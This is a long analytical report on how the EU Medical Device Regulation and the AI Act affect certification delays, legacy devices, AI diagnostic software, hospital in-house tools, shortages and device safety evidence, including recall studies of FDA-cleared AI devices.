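Device makers' access to notified bodies has improved a great deal. In 2023, 20% of those surveyed needed an agreement with a notified body but didn't have one. The share fell to 4% in 2024 and was 7% in 2025. The small rise means little because the 7% represents only ten firms. When asked why they had no agreement, three said one was in process and only one was still looking for a body. The survey may somewhat overstate the improvement because it misses firms that left the market after failing to find a body.

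By February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 MDR applications, only about 3% of the total. They now cite a lack of resources much less often. In October 2022, it accounted for 61 of the 232 reasons given for refusals (26%), according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. By February 2026, it accounted for 30 of 524 (6%). The most common reasons are now that the product is outside the scope of the body's designation (30%) or that the application is incomplete (25%). The exact counts are unreliable, since some of these running totals have gone down over time, but the shift is large.

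Manufacturers can have trouble finding a notified body even when refusal rates are low. The surveys leave out contacts before a formal application, so a manufacturer that telephones five bodies and is turned down by all of them doesn't appear in the figures. Few of the 52 bodies may be designated to assess an unusual device.

Notified bodies' client counts are weak evidence of whether manufacturers are leaving the market. The number of MDR clients fell only slightly, from 13,875 in October 2024 to 13,619 in December 2025, but the total could hide many departures if other firms needed a notified body for the first time. Team-NB members cancelled 1,090 certificates in 2025, up from 714 in 2024 but close to the usual level before the MDR. Reasons included firms closing, ending production or moving to another body.

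### What causes the delays now?

Certification hasn't become faster as notified bodies have grown, which suggests that a shortage of assessors is no longer the main cause of delays. In June 2025, 38% of notified bodies said that a quality management and product certificate took 19 months or more, compared with 41% in February 2026. This isn't conclusive, because many certificates issued in early 2026 go back to the rush of applications in 2024.

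Team-NB claims that notified bodies have had "more than enough resources" and now have too many. Its members employed 8% fewer assessors in 2025 than in 2024 and used 21% fewer subcontractors. Team-NB represents the bodies, so it has an interest in blaming others for delays. The institute's data, which cover all the bodies, show almost no change in assessment staff in the second half of 2025, at about 4,900 full-time equivalents. That doesn't confirm widespread layoffs or suggest that bodies were desperate to hire. But staff with clinical expertise fell from 992 to 854, so there could be a shortage of specialists even if there are enough assessors overall.

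Incomplete files are a more convincing explanation. In October 2025, only 14 of 51 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Team-NB says that 65% of MDR files lack half of the necessary information. It also reports that files have improved since 2021, but its percentages for the earlier years are probably shares of bodies rather than files, because they match whole numbers of bodies, such as 13 out of 36. Part of the reported improvement may therefore come from a change in what was measured.

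Many files also arrive late. In December 2025, 48 of 52 bodies said that manufacturers asked to delay their technical documentation, and 20 of those 48 said this affected more than half of their files. Yet 80% of manufacturers say they meet the deadlines agreed with their notified body. Both reports could be true of a firm that asks for three more months and then delivers on the new date.

Notified bodies estimated in June 2025 that a file spends 44% of the assessment period with them and 56% with the manufacturer. For a certificate that takes 16 months, that is about seven months with the notified body and nine with the manufacturer. If the notified body worked twice as fast, the certificate would still take about 12.5 months. Hiring more assessors can therefore shorten only part of the wait.

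The time a file spends with the manufacturer isn't always the manufacturer's fault. If one notified body asks for a study that another would not require, the months spent on that study count as the manufacturer's time. A file may also look incomplete because the body never explained what it wanted. One manufacturer complained of having to rewrite dozens of documents repeatedly, even during the assessment. The European Commission concludes that bodies apply the rules differently and that incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence prolongs assessments. The surveys don't measure how much of the delay comes from these differences. Researchers could investigate this by sending the same file to several bodies and comparing their questions.

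The shortage of assessors could also return. In December 2025, 22 of 52 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the devices they intended to move to the MDR. If the remaining clients wait until 2027, their files will arrive together. Team-NB says a new assessor needs 12 to 18 months of training.

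## Keeping old devices or avoiding certification

Manufacturers can delay getting an MDR certificate because the law lets them keep selling legacy devices in the meantime, provided they don't change those devices much. This restriction may not matter for a bone screw that has worked well for twenty years, but a firm that makes AI software could have a better version ready and still be selling hospitals the old one.

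### What a manufacturer may change

Article 120 of the MDR sets the conditions for selling a legacy device. Among other conditions, the device must still comply with the old directive, its design and intended purpose must not change significantly, and it must not present an unacceptable risk to health or safety (*Article 120 123 consolidated*, a copy of the amended text from the German consultancy Johner Institute). The MDR's rules on registration, incident reporting and monitoring after sale already apply to legacy devices, so the manufacturer mainly postpones the new assessment and the clinical evidence it requires.

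Whether a software update is allowed depends on what counts as a significant change. MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) gives examples, and the table shows how they apply to the lung cancer software.

| Change to the software | Can the maker keep selling it as a legacy device? |
|---|---|
| Fixing a bug, so that the software meets its original specification again | Yes |
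| Closing a security hole | Yes |
| Returning results faster | Yes |
| Limiting use to a narrower group of patients | Yes |
| Retraining the model in a way that may alter diagnoses | No |
| Adding a function that detects pneumonia | No |
| Displaying results in a new way that may alter treatment | No |
| Offering the software for a new group of patients | No |

Permitted changes must not worsen the balance of risks and benefits, but improving that balance does not make a significant change permissible. A new algorithm counts as a significant change if it affects how the device works and may alter the diagnosis, even if the new diagnoses are more accurate.

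The guidance is also inconsistent. Its text permits an algorithm change that doesn't affect diagnosis or treatment, but its flowchart classifies any algorithm change as significant. A manufacturer can ask its notified body to confirm in writing that an update is acceptable, but the guidance isn't legally binding, so a cautious firm may follow the stricter flowchart.

Suppose the X-ray software has an old certificate and finds 60% of cancers in patients with scarred lungs. The manufacturer retrains the model on more of these patients, and it now finds 80%. Notified bodies can no longer issue certificates under the old directives, so the new version needs a full MDR certificate, which takes 18 months. If the hospitals using the software see 50 such cancers a year, the old version will miss

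50 × (0.80 − 0.60) × 1.5 = 15

cancers that the new one would have found in that time. (These numbers are invented.)

Manufacturers can avoid this delay in some cases, because MDCG treats a change as non-significant if it is part of a corrective action that the national authority has assessed and accepted. If the manufacturer reports the 60% as a safety problem and the authority accepts the retrained model as the remedy, the firm can release it without waiting for an MDR certificate. The same update may be unacceptable if the firm presents it as an improvement. Firms may be reluctant to describe their own product as defective, because hospitals might stop using it and patients might sue. Still, Article 120 mainly discourages gradual improvement and does not prevent a manufacturer from fixing a hazard that the authorities recognise.

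Some of the delay would exist without the MDR. If a notified body had approved a device under the old directives, the manufacturer already had to report design changes to that body. Now a significant change also requires an assessment of the whole product under the MDR. The difference is greatest for software in the old class I, whose manufacturers could release updates without asking a notified body. For those products the MDR causes more delay, but it also provides the first independent check.

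### The similar clause in the AI Act

The AI Act's exemption for software already on sale (Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council) is more generous than the MDR's in one respect.

| | Legacy device under the MDR | Existing AI device under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How a product qualifies | It had an old certificate or declaration before 26 May 2021 | One unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in use before 2 August 2028 |
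| What ends the exemption | A significant change in design or intended purpose | A significant change in design |
| Last possible date | End of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device | None in general; 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities |

Legacy status under the MDR only postpones certification, but under the AI Act, a manufacturer that sells only to private clinics could avoid the high-risk duties for as long as it does not change the device's design.

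The exemption could be much shorter for software sold to public hospitals. Article 111(2) requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" to comply by 2 August 2030. The clause doesn't specify whether a public hospital is a public authority. If so, a manufacturer with many public customers gains only two years and would probably not maintain a separate old version for private clinics after that.

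The earlier licence example gives an idea of the incentive. The AI layer cost 110,000 euros over five years, and each licence brought in 500 euros a year. A firm with exempt software would have to comply with the AI Act if it released a major improvement, so the improvement would have to bring in

110,000 / (5 × 500) = 44

extra licences a year just to cover that cost. A firm with thousands of customers might release it anyway to keep them. A firm with 120 might wait until it had several improvements and release them together, or never release them.

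The two exemptions also interact. Legacy software in class IIa or IIb can stay on sale under the MDR until 31 December 2028, nearly five months after the AI Act's duties begin. If a manufacturer gets an MDR certificate for a substantially redesigned version and sells the first unit in July 2028, that version is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, but if it does so in November, both laws apply in full. If the assessment takes 18 months, the manufacturer would have to start it by about January 2027 to get the exemption.

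This deadline could benefit patients by getting some improvements to them sooner, and the notified body would still check the new version under the MDR. But firms might launch products before they are ready and then have a reason not to change them.

Radiology provides some evidence of how firms respond to a deadline like this. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, studied 173 CE-marked AI products listed in a public register. The number of new products rose from 33 in 2019 to 44 in 2020, then fell to 24 in 2021, when the MDR took effect, and to 4 in 2022. This pattern is consistent with firms hurrying to launch under the old directives.

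But Antonissen and colleagues attribute the fall to a saturated market that put off investors, as well as to the MDR. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* (Obuchowicz, Lasek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same register and attributes the peak to the pandemic, which made more chest images and research money available. It counts 8 new products for 2022 and 13 for 2023, so the low figure for 2022 may partly reflect late registration or stricter selection. Its counts still show a steep fall from 50 in 2020. Products in the old class I had the most to gain from beating the deadline, so it would help to know whether they made up most of the 2020 launches.

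### How much of the market is still old?

In October 2025, more than four years after the MDR took effect, most devices in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of 152 makers probably still lacked an MDR certificate. The makers had 134,018 devices from the old directives on the market and 49,671 covered by MDR certificates, counting every catalogue number separately. Some devices may appear in both figures, because a manufacturer could have counted one that it had since moved to the MDR. If there is no overlap, the legacy share is

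134,018 / (134,018 + 49,671) ≈ 73%.

At the other extreme, all the certified devices except the 3,121 that were new to the market also appear in the first figure. The share is then

(134,018 − 46,550) / (134,018 + 3,121) ≈ 64%.

These shares don't measure how often hospitals use the old devices, and a few manufacturers with long catalogues can account for most of the totals. Many of the old devices are also in the process of being certified, since notified bodies were already reviewing 78,055 of these makers' devices.

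In 2025, 38% of surveyed manufacturers had MDR certificates for a tenth or less of the products they intended to move to the MDR, while 35% had them for more than nine-tenths. In 2023, the figures were 57% and 22%, though many of the respondents were different.

So far, most of the work has gone into recertifying old products. Only 6% of the devices covered by the makers' MDR certificates were new to the market, and the makers described 16 as novel and four as breakthroughs. Recertification can improve safety if it uncovers faults in old products, but it takes up the time of engineers and assessors who could have worked on new ones.

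For AI, the best figures come from Obuchowicz and colleagues, who found 222 radiology products in the register in August 2024.

| Class | Certified under the old directives | Certified under the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| I | 58 | 1 |
| IIa | 66 | 49 |
| IIb | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 125 | 80 |

Another eight products had a certification of unknown class and nine had none. So 125 of the 222 products (56%) were still on the market under the old rules. For class I, "certified" generally means the manufacturer declared compliance itself. The share under the old rules has probably fallen since. According to *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine*, the register has grown to 265 products. If all the additions had MDR certificates and none of the old products had moved to the MDR or left the market, the share would now be 47% (125 of 265).

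### Are the old products less safe?

The 58 products in the old class I cause the most concern, because they could reach hospitals without an independent check by a notified body. The exemption lets manufacturers that meet its conditions keep selling such software without that check until the end of 2028, more than seven years after the MDR took effect.

But the older products are also better studied. Antonissen and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of their 173 products. The share was 81% among the 85 products that had already been in a 2020 review, which implies about half for the 88 newer ones. The relative difference was larger for studies of how the software affects doctors' decisions, patients or costs. About 43% of the older products had such a study, compared with roughly 19% of the newer ones.

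This doesn't prove that the older products work better. They have had more time to attract researchers, and some weaker ones may have disappeared before the second review. Only 45% of the papers added since 2020 were independent of the vendor. An advantage of leaving a design unchanged is that a study from 2021 still describes the software a hospital uses today. After a major update, the old results may no longer apply.

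### How Rule 11 moved software into higher classes

Under the old directives, much medical software was in class I. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) put diagnostic software in at least class IIa.

In the radiology register, 58 of the 125 products under the old directives (46%) are in class I, compared with only one of the 80 under the MDR. The share in class IIb rose from less than 1% to 38%. The two groups contain different products, so part of the shift could come from newer software doing riskier work, but that can hardly explain why class I nearly disappeared.

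In the Austrian survey, manufacturers expected 20,747 of their old devices, about 15% of the total, to move up a class and need a notified body for the first time. That figure includes devices other than software, probably many of them reusable surgical instruments.

Rule 11 requires class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration of health. The register lists no product in that class, although 28 of its products are for lung cancer and 24 for stroke. On a strict reading of the rule, some of these could be in too low a class. The more likely explanation is that notified bodies accept a lower class when a radiologist also reads the image. This would be a dispute over how to interpret Rule 11 rather than evasion, because a notified body has examined the manufacturer's classification. No notified body examines a class I declaration before sale.

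### Software that does not follow the rules

Rule 11 gave firms more reason to claim that their software belongs in class I or isn't a medical device. Some of these claims are correct. For example, a program that only schedules appointments doesn't need clinical evidence.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many of the claims are false. The radiology register contains only one class I product under the MDR, which suggests that false claims are rare among the products it lists. But the register relies on information from vendors, and a firm that wants to avoid attention has little reason to list its products. It also leaves out consumer apps and most software outside radiology. The nine products without certification may be unfinished, since a listing doesn't mean any hospital uses them.

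The evidence is clearer that firms advertise functions their certificates don't cover. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which examined software for detecting and measuring bleeding in the brain, found that some vendors marketed volume measurement without certification for it. A doctor may use the volume of a bleed to judge how serious it is, so a wrong measurement could affect treatment. The MDR may have made this worse by preventing makers of legacy software from adding a medical function without a new certificate. But the old directives already banned advertising uncertified functions, and some vendors would probably have done it without the MDR.

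The review also reports that some tools had old certificates due to expire by 2024, and that none of their makers disclosed a plan to move to the MDR. It suggests these tools might soon lose access to the EU market. However, the 2023 extension allowed many devices to stay on sale beyond the expiry date on their certificates. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a product is still legal from that date alone, or from the fact that its maker hasn't disclosed a plan.

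Users are unlikely to notice many violations. A survey cited in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Radiology, found that only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the MDR and monitoring after sale, compared with 10% of those who didn't use them. Some noncompliance may therefore come from ignorance rather than a decision to avoid costs, especially in hospitals that adapt software themselves.

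Market surveillance authorities could check whether software is in the right class, but they need to know which products exist. According to the European Commission, the old European device database was limited in scope and closed to the public, and its replacement, Eudamed, was delayed. With a complete database, researchers could draw a random sample of class I software, have two independent experts apply Rule 11 to each product, and count the products in too low a class. To find out whether the MDR had caused the problem, they would also need to know how many products were misclassified under the old rules before 2021. A higher count afterwards would not be enough to show this, because the same software may have been correctly classified until Rule 11 took effect.

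### General-purpose chatbots in the clinic

A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a patient may be using software that has never had a medical assessment. This doesn't necessarily break device law. Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer defines in its labelling, instructions and advertising. A chatbot promoted for writing and general questions doesn't become a medical device just because a doctor uses it for a diagnosis, but the MDR applies if the company advertises it for diagnosing patients.

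Some doctors use chatbots this way. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 general practitioners in the United Kingdom in 2024, and 20% said they had used generative AI in clinical practice. Among those who gave details, 28% said they had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. The survey did not measure how often doctors followed the advice or what happened to patients.

These results are useful for judging the effect of the MDR because Great Britain, where nearly all of these doctors work, never adopted it. Chatbots are cheap, immediately available and able to answer questions on almost any condition, so many doctors would use them under any device law. The MDR could still increase chatbot use in the EU if it makes specialised software scarcer or more expensive. Researchers could measure that effect by checking whether doctors turned to chatbots more often in hospitals that lost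 a certified product than in similar hospitals that kept it.

Whether this makes patients less safe depends on the alternative. A chatbot might prevent a mistake by reminding a tired doctor of a rare disease, but it might also replace X-ray software that a manufacturer has tested on thousands of relevant images and must monitor after sale. The chatbot's provider may also change the underlying model without telling the doctor, so a hospital's test from March may be a poor guide to the version in use in June. Legacy devices have the opposite problem, because their makers can't easily improve them.

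### Tools built in hospitals

A hospital that builds its own software does not need a notified body if it meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. The hospital must not produce the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. It must have an appropriate quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review its experience with it. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance.

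Under this last condition, a hospital can more easily justify building its own X-ray software if the only supplier of a suitable product leaves the EU. The MDR can therefore lead hospitals to replace certified software with tools they build themselves. But many hospitals have other reasons to build tools, such as an unusual patient group or a research team that wants to try out its own model.

The published evidence on how often this happens is weak. EANM, the European Association for Nuclear Medicine, complains in a position paper that the duties for in-house devices, especially quality management and monitoring after sale, are often too heavy for clinicians and researchers. It also reports that hospitals and small firms develop promising devices but have to restrict them to research because they can't meet the MDR's requirements. Its examples of software that is hard to certify include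 a tool that calculates the radiation dose in treatments with radioactive drugs. The association represents people who build and use such tools, and it gives no counts. Researchers could start counting cases by collecting the declarations that hospitals have to publish.

If EANM is right, the MDR encourages some in-house tools and discourages others. A tool that stays in the laboratory can neither harm nor help patients. The association wants doctors to be able to use well-validated software that lacks certification, provided that they take responsibility for the consequences and that any changes to the software are controlled. It also welcomes a Commission proposal to let hospitals share in-house devices on a non-commercial basis. Sharing could give more patients access to a useful tool and spread the cost of maintaining it, but it would remove the safeguard of having the people who built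 the software work in the same institution as the people who use it.

An in-house tool can be as safe as a certified one. A hospital can train X-ray software on images from its own scanners and patients, and may notice errors sooner than a distant manufacturer would. But it may have too few cases to detect a fault that affects only one patient in a thousand, and the engineer who understands the model may leave. No notified body checks the tool before doctors use it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't fill that gap. EANM itself argues that generative AI needs a more comprehensive assessment than the MDR currently provides.

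## Whether devices and patients became safer

The European Commission evaluated the MDR and IVDR for over a year but could not determine whether devices now injure fewer patients. Other studies suggest that poorly tested devices cause more problems after sale, and the MDR requires more testing. Doctors and patient groups report that patients suffer when useful devices are no longer available. The Commission lacked the patient health data to measure either effect.

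### How the Commission evaluated the two laws

The evaluation covers April 2017 to the end of 2024. Officials compared surveys, consultation responses, position papers, workshops and official records, and treated a finding as robust only if at least two independent sources supported it. They then used their judgement, rather than a formula, to score each question on a five-point scale from −− (strong negative impact) through 0 (neutral or mixed) to ++ (strong positive impact), and gave short reasons for the scores.

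The sources may be less independent than this method requires. The same manufacturer could answer the survey, respond to the consultation and belong to an association that submitted a position paper, so its complaint would appear in three sources. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of some of the Commission's evaluations, did not review this one.

The Commission judged the laws' effectiveness in five areas. It gave four of them negative scores: legal certainty and trust, notified bodies and clinical evidence, the functioning of the market, and simplification. Only monitoring after sale received a positive score. Most of these scores measure how well the regulatory system runs, so the four negative ones don't mean that devices became more dangerous.

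One question is about whether the requirements for clinical evidence did make devices safer and better. The Commission scored it "0/+", meaning mixed with some positive impact. But the evidence for that score covers the cost of clinical evaluations, the number of proposed studies, access to scientific advice and the quality of manufacturers' reports. All of these could improve without devices injuring fewer patients.

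The positive score for monitoring after sale has firmer evidence behind it.

| What the Commission counted | Change |
|---|---|
| Serious incident reports from manufacturers, 2022–2024 | Up more than 20% |
| Periodic safety reports from manufacturers, 2022–2024 | Up more than 30% |
| Reports of corrective actions, 2022–2024 | Up about 1% |
| Product samples checked by authorities, since the new laws applied | More than eight times as many |
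| Exchanges between authorities about whether devices comply, same period | Up more than 25% |
| On-site inspections, same period | No change |

Authorities are evidently looking at more products and talking to each other more often. This should help them find the next faulty implant sooner, though the figures don't show that they have found one.

The opinions the Commission collected add little. It reports that 76.5% of citizens in its public consultation thought authorities monitored devices well enough, but that figure may represent just 13 out of 17 people. Only 16 citizens answered another question in the same consultation.

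### Are the benefits "materialising"?

The Commission concludes that the benefits for patients and health systems "are materialising" through safer, better devices and more transparency, but elsewhere it writes that the benefits for patients have not yet fully materialised. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to safeguards, such as stricter evidence requirements and closer coordination, and the second to their effect on patients.

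It also notes that no major safety crisis has occurred under the new laws. This is encouraging, but such crises are rare. Three led to the reform (the breast implants, hips and meshes), and all had come to light within about 18 years of the main device directive of 1993. Suppose crises come to light at random about once every six years. The chance of none in the four and a half years between May 2021 and the evaluation would then be

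e^(−4.5 / 6) ≈ 47%,

even if the MDR had made no difference. Crises can also take years to discover, as the breast implant case did, and most devices on sale during this period still had their old certificates.

A comparison with the period before the reform would be more informative, but the Commission could not make one because nobody had compiled EU-wide statistics on device safety under the old directives. Most of the available figures date from 2006 to 2012. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals, supply chains and clinical studies just as the MDR took effect. The Commission therefore asked only whether the trends it saw were consistent with the laws' aims, and did not claim that the laws had caused them.

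The Commission is similarly cautious about how many devices patients have lost, writing that it cannot credibly estimate how far the laws alone have affected availability. Yet it concludes that they have made some devices harder to get, especially innovative and niche ones, and that this has harmed the protection of patients' health. These effects, it adds, "risk offsetting" some of the intended benefits. This is close to saying that the laws backfired, but the Commission still expects the benefits to outweigh the costs in the end.

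### Devices approved first in Europe

Another way to test strict rules is to compare devices that came to market under different ones. In a 2016 cohort study in the BMJ, Hwang, Sokolov, Franklin and colleagues examined heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received CE marking between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Regulatory Approvals of Medical Devices in the EU vs the US*. American regulators generally demanded more clinical evidence for such devices than the old EU directives did. The table shows the results, from Cardiac Interventions Today's *Safety Issues Compared for Devices First Approved in Europe*.

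| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Of these, approved in both markets | 129 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Hwang and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 2.9, meaning that at any given time after approval, a device approved first in the EU was about 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the effect could be modest or very large.

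Every device in the study had CE marking, so the 77 approved first in the United States had passed both systems. Of the 232 approved first in Europe, 103 had not received American approval. If the 129 that did receive it had alerts or recalls at the same 14% rate as the American group, they would account for about 18 of the 62 European-first devices with alerts or recalls. The other 103 devices would account for 44, a rate of 43%. The whole difference between the groups could therefore come from devices that had not received American approval.

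If American regulators would have rejected those devices, this is a good argument for strict rules. But some manufacturers may never have applied in the United States, perhaps because they were small or expected few sales there. The published totals can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

The study also counts alerts and recalls rather than injured patients. One alert may concern a misprinted label and another a heart valve that breaks. The study also leaves out what patients gained from earlier access. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) looked at 27 devices with new CE marking for ten heart and vascular procedures. Only seven of them also had American approval, which came three to seven years after European approval, a long wait for patients if the device works.

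European patients may have gained less from this head start than the earlier approval dates would imply. One of the researchers told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a new device. Their caution was reasonable, since manufacturers had published the results of the main trials for only 37 of the 75 most innovative devices in the study.

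Later research has not settled whether stricter approval leads to fewer recalls. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, published in 2025, covers several comparisons of the two main American routes to market. One route, premarket approval, generally requires clinical evidence. The other, 510(k), requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the review, some studies found more recalls under 510(k) and others found more under premarket approval. One possible reason is that premarket approval handles the riskiest devices, which might have more recalls however well regulators check them.

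### Did the MDR produce better evidence?

Hwang's study supports the MDR only if the MDR actually improved the evidence behind devices. Its rules do require better evidence, for example by making it harder to avoid a clinical study. The maker of an implant or a class III device may skip the study by showing that its product is equivalent to another device. If a competitor makes that device, the maker needs a contract with the competitor that gives it full access to the device's technical file. BEUC's *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), a paper from the main European consumer organisation, warns that the Commission's plan to simplify the MDR would make this exemption easier to use.

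Doctors still see too little of the clinical evidence on devices. *Towards an MDR and IVDR that provide high-quality care for patients* (2025), a submission from BioMed Alliance, an association of European medical societies, cites reviews of 641 studies of high-risk devices. The studies included more than 1.9 million patients, but the reviews found that the published clinical evidence was limited. Manufacturers may have shown notified bodies better data than they published, but doctors can't check this because the full clinical evaluation reports are confidential.

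The MDR also created panels of medical experts to review how notified bodies assess the clinical evidence for some high-risk devices. BioMed Alliance, which represents medical societies, reports cases in which a panel considered the clinical data insufficient and the device appears to have received CE marking anyway. The panels only advise, so a notified body can disagree with them, and may sometimes have good reasons, such as new data from the manufacturer. The societies complain that the panels rarely learn what happened to their advice.

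Studies done after a device goes on sale could fill some of these gaps, and the MDR generally requires manufacturers of high-risk devices to plan them. But in the Commission's survey, 23 of 45 notified bodies said that fewer than half of the manufacturers of class III and implantable devices carried out their follow-up as planned. A device may therefore be certified on the expectation of evidence that its manufacturer has not collected.

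### Patients who lost a device

The Commission heard repeatedly that shortages affected children, people with rare diseases and people who need implants in unusual sizes. These reports come from surveys, position papers and an outside study. In its chapter on effectiveness, the Commission doesn't name the withdrawn products, say what doctors used instead, or report what happened to patients. BEUC notes that nobody clearly understands the root causes of the reported withdrawals and shortages.

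Children's heart devices show why doctors worry and why the harm is hard to measure. Some babies are born with the two main arteries of the heart swapped, so too little oxygen reaches the body. A doctor may need to pass a small balloon through a blood vessel into the heart to widen the opening between the upper chambers, often within hours or days of birth. Very few babies need this, so manufacturers earn little from these balloons to pay for certification.

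If a manufacturer withdrew its balloon, a doctor might use another firm's product, adapt a device meant for something else or send the baby for surgery. Another firm's product might be just as safe, but the other two options could be much worse. Researchers would have to compare complications before and after the withdrawal. In an invented example, hospitals treat 200 babies in the two years before it and 200 in the two years after, and serious complications rise from 8 (4%) to 16 (8%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +9 percentage points. A study of this size could therefore miss a doubling of serious harm, so finding no statistically significant increase would be weak evidence that children were unharmed.

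Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities in advance when interrupting the supply of a device or withdrawing it could put patients or public health at risk. These notices are the best official count of dangerous supply problems. Manufacturers had sent 40 by the time of the Commission's evaluation, about a third of them for devices with no alternative. That is few for a market with more than two million products, but manufacturers themselves judge whether patients are at risk, and the count excludes devices withdrawn before 2025.

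Reports from healthcare staff suggest a wider problem. Almost 60% of the healthcare professionals the Commission heard from had faced device shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of hospital pharmacists reported shortages in their hospitals. These figures include shortages caused by the pandemic and disrupted supply chains, which would have happened under any device law.

National authorities can limit the harm by allowing a device without the usual assessment when patients need it. They have done so 750 times under the MDR and 49 times under the IVDR. The number of devices is smaller because several countries often exempt the same one. Some exemptions probably covered pandemic supplies. An exemption can keep a useful product in hospitals while its manufacturer waits for a certificate, but it can't help if the manufacturer has stopped making the product.

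If the IVDR's paperwork led a hospital laboratory to drop an in-house test, doctors might have to treat patients without the result, because there may be no commercial test to replace it. The Commission cites a large Belgian university hospital where about half of the diagnostic tests were in-house and 70% of those had no commercial equivalent. It also reports a forecast that hospitals would discontinue 75% of in-house tests, but the forecast comes from healthcare workers and patients who oppose the requirements.

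### Recalls of AI devices

Most research on failures of AI devices comes from the United States, where the regulator publishes recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by late 2024 with the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

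Nearly all the devices had come to market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require tests on patients. Lee and colleagues checked the FDA's public summaries to see whether each device's manufacturer had reported clinical validation, meaning a test on data from real patients. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company. If 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would.

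Missing validation is a plausible cause of recalls. A firm that never tests its X-ray software on real patients can easily miss a fault that radiologists notice in the first month of use. But a firm that skips validation may also be careless in other ways, and some firms may have tested their products without reporting it. The study therefore can't show how many recalls a validation requirement would prevent.

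Recalls also came early. Lee and colleagues report that 43% happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. In a survival analysis that allows for this, they estimate that 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that. The yearly risk thus fell from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then 0.9%, so recalls were still more common at the start.

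Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these firms to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that large firms sell more units and have better systems for finding and reporting faults.

Two other studies of American devices suggest the same. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after approval. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that missing information on clinical performance was among the strongest predictors of a recall. Both studies cover largely the same devices as Lee and colleagues' study, so the three findings are not independent.

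A recall usually means a correction, such as a software update, and few AI devices have left the American market for good. None of the three studies measures how many patients the faults harmed. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), researchers have hardly ever tested whether patients do better with these tools than without them. So even when a device works as intended, it's often unclear how much patients would lose if its maker withdrew it.

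### Which law would have caught the faults?

The table sorts the American recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave and compares each cause with the EU's two laws. The last two columns are a rough reading of the legal duties, since Lee and colleagues did not study European law.

| Cause | Recalls | Units affected | Covered by the MDR? | What the AI Act would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 | Yes, through clinical evidence and accuracy | Checks on training data; accuracy by patient group, where appropriate |
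| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 | Yes, through software reliability | Explicit rules on robustness; logs |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 | Yes | Nothing specific |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 | Yes | Nothing specific |

The two remaining recalls presumably concern changes made after sale, the only other category in the study.

The MDR covers all four causes in the table. It also addresses the main weakness Lee and colleagues identified, because a notified body should not certify diagnostic software without clinical evidence. The American results are therefore a better argument for enforcing the MDR than for adding the AI Act. In Europe, the products most like the unvalidated American ones are probably legacy class I devices, which no notified body has had to check.

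The AI Act could matter most for the 109 diagnostic and measurement errors, but the study doesn't show how many came from the AI model. Suppose X-ray software finds a tumour in the left lung, but a programming mistake makes it mark the right lung. Ordinary software testing under the MDR should catch that. If the software misses tumours in scarred lungs because its training images included few such cases, the AI Act's rules on data give the manufacturer an extra chance to notice. BEUC names biased results and poor training data among the risks that device law does not explicitly address. Researchers would have to read the recall notices and separate faults in the model from faults in the rest of the device to learn how often these problems cause recalls.

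### Why incident counts cannot settle the matter

The number of incident reports depends on three things:

reports = devices in use × incidents per device × share of incidents reported.

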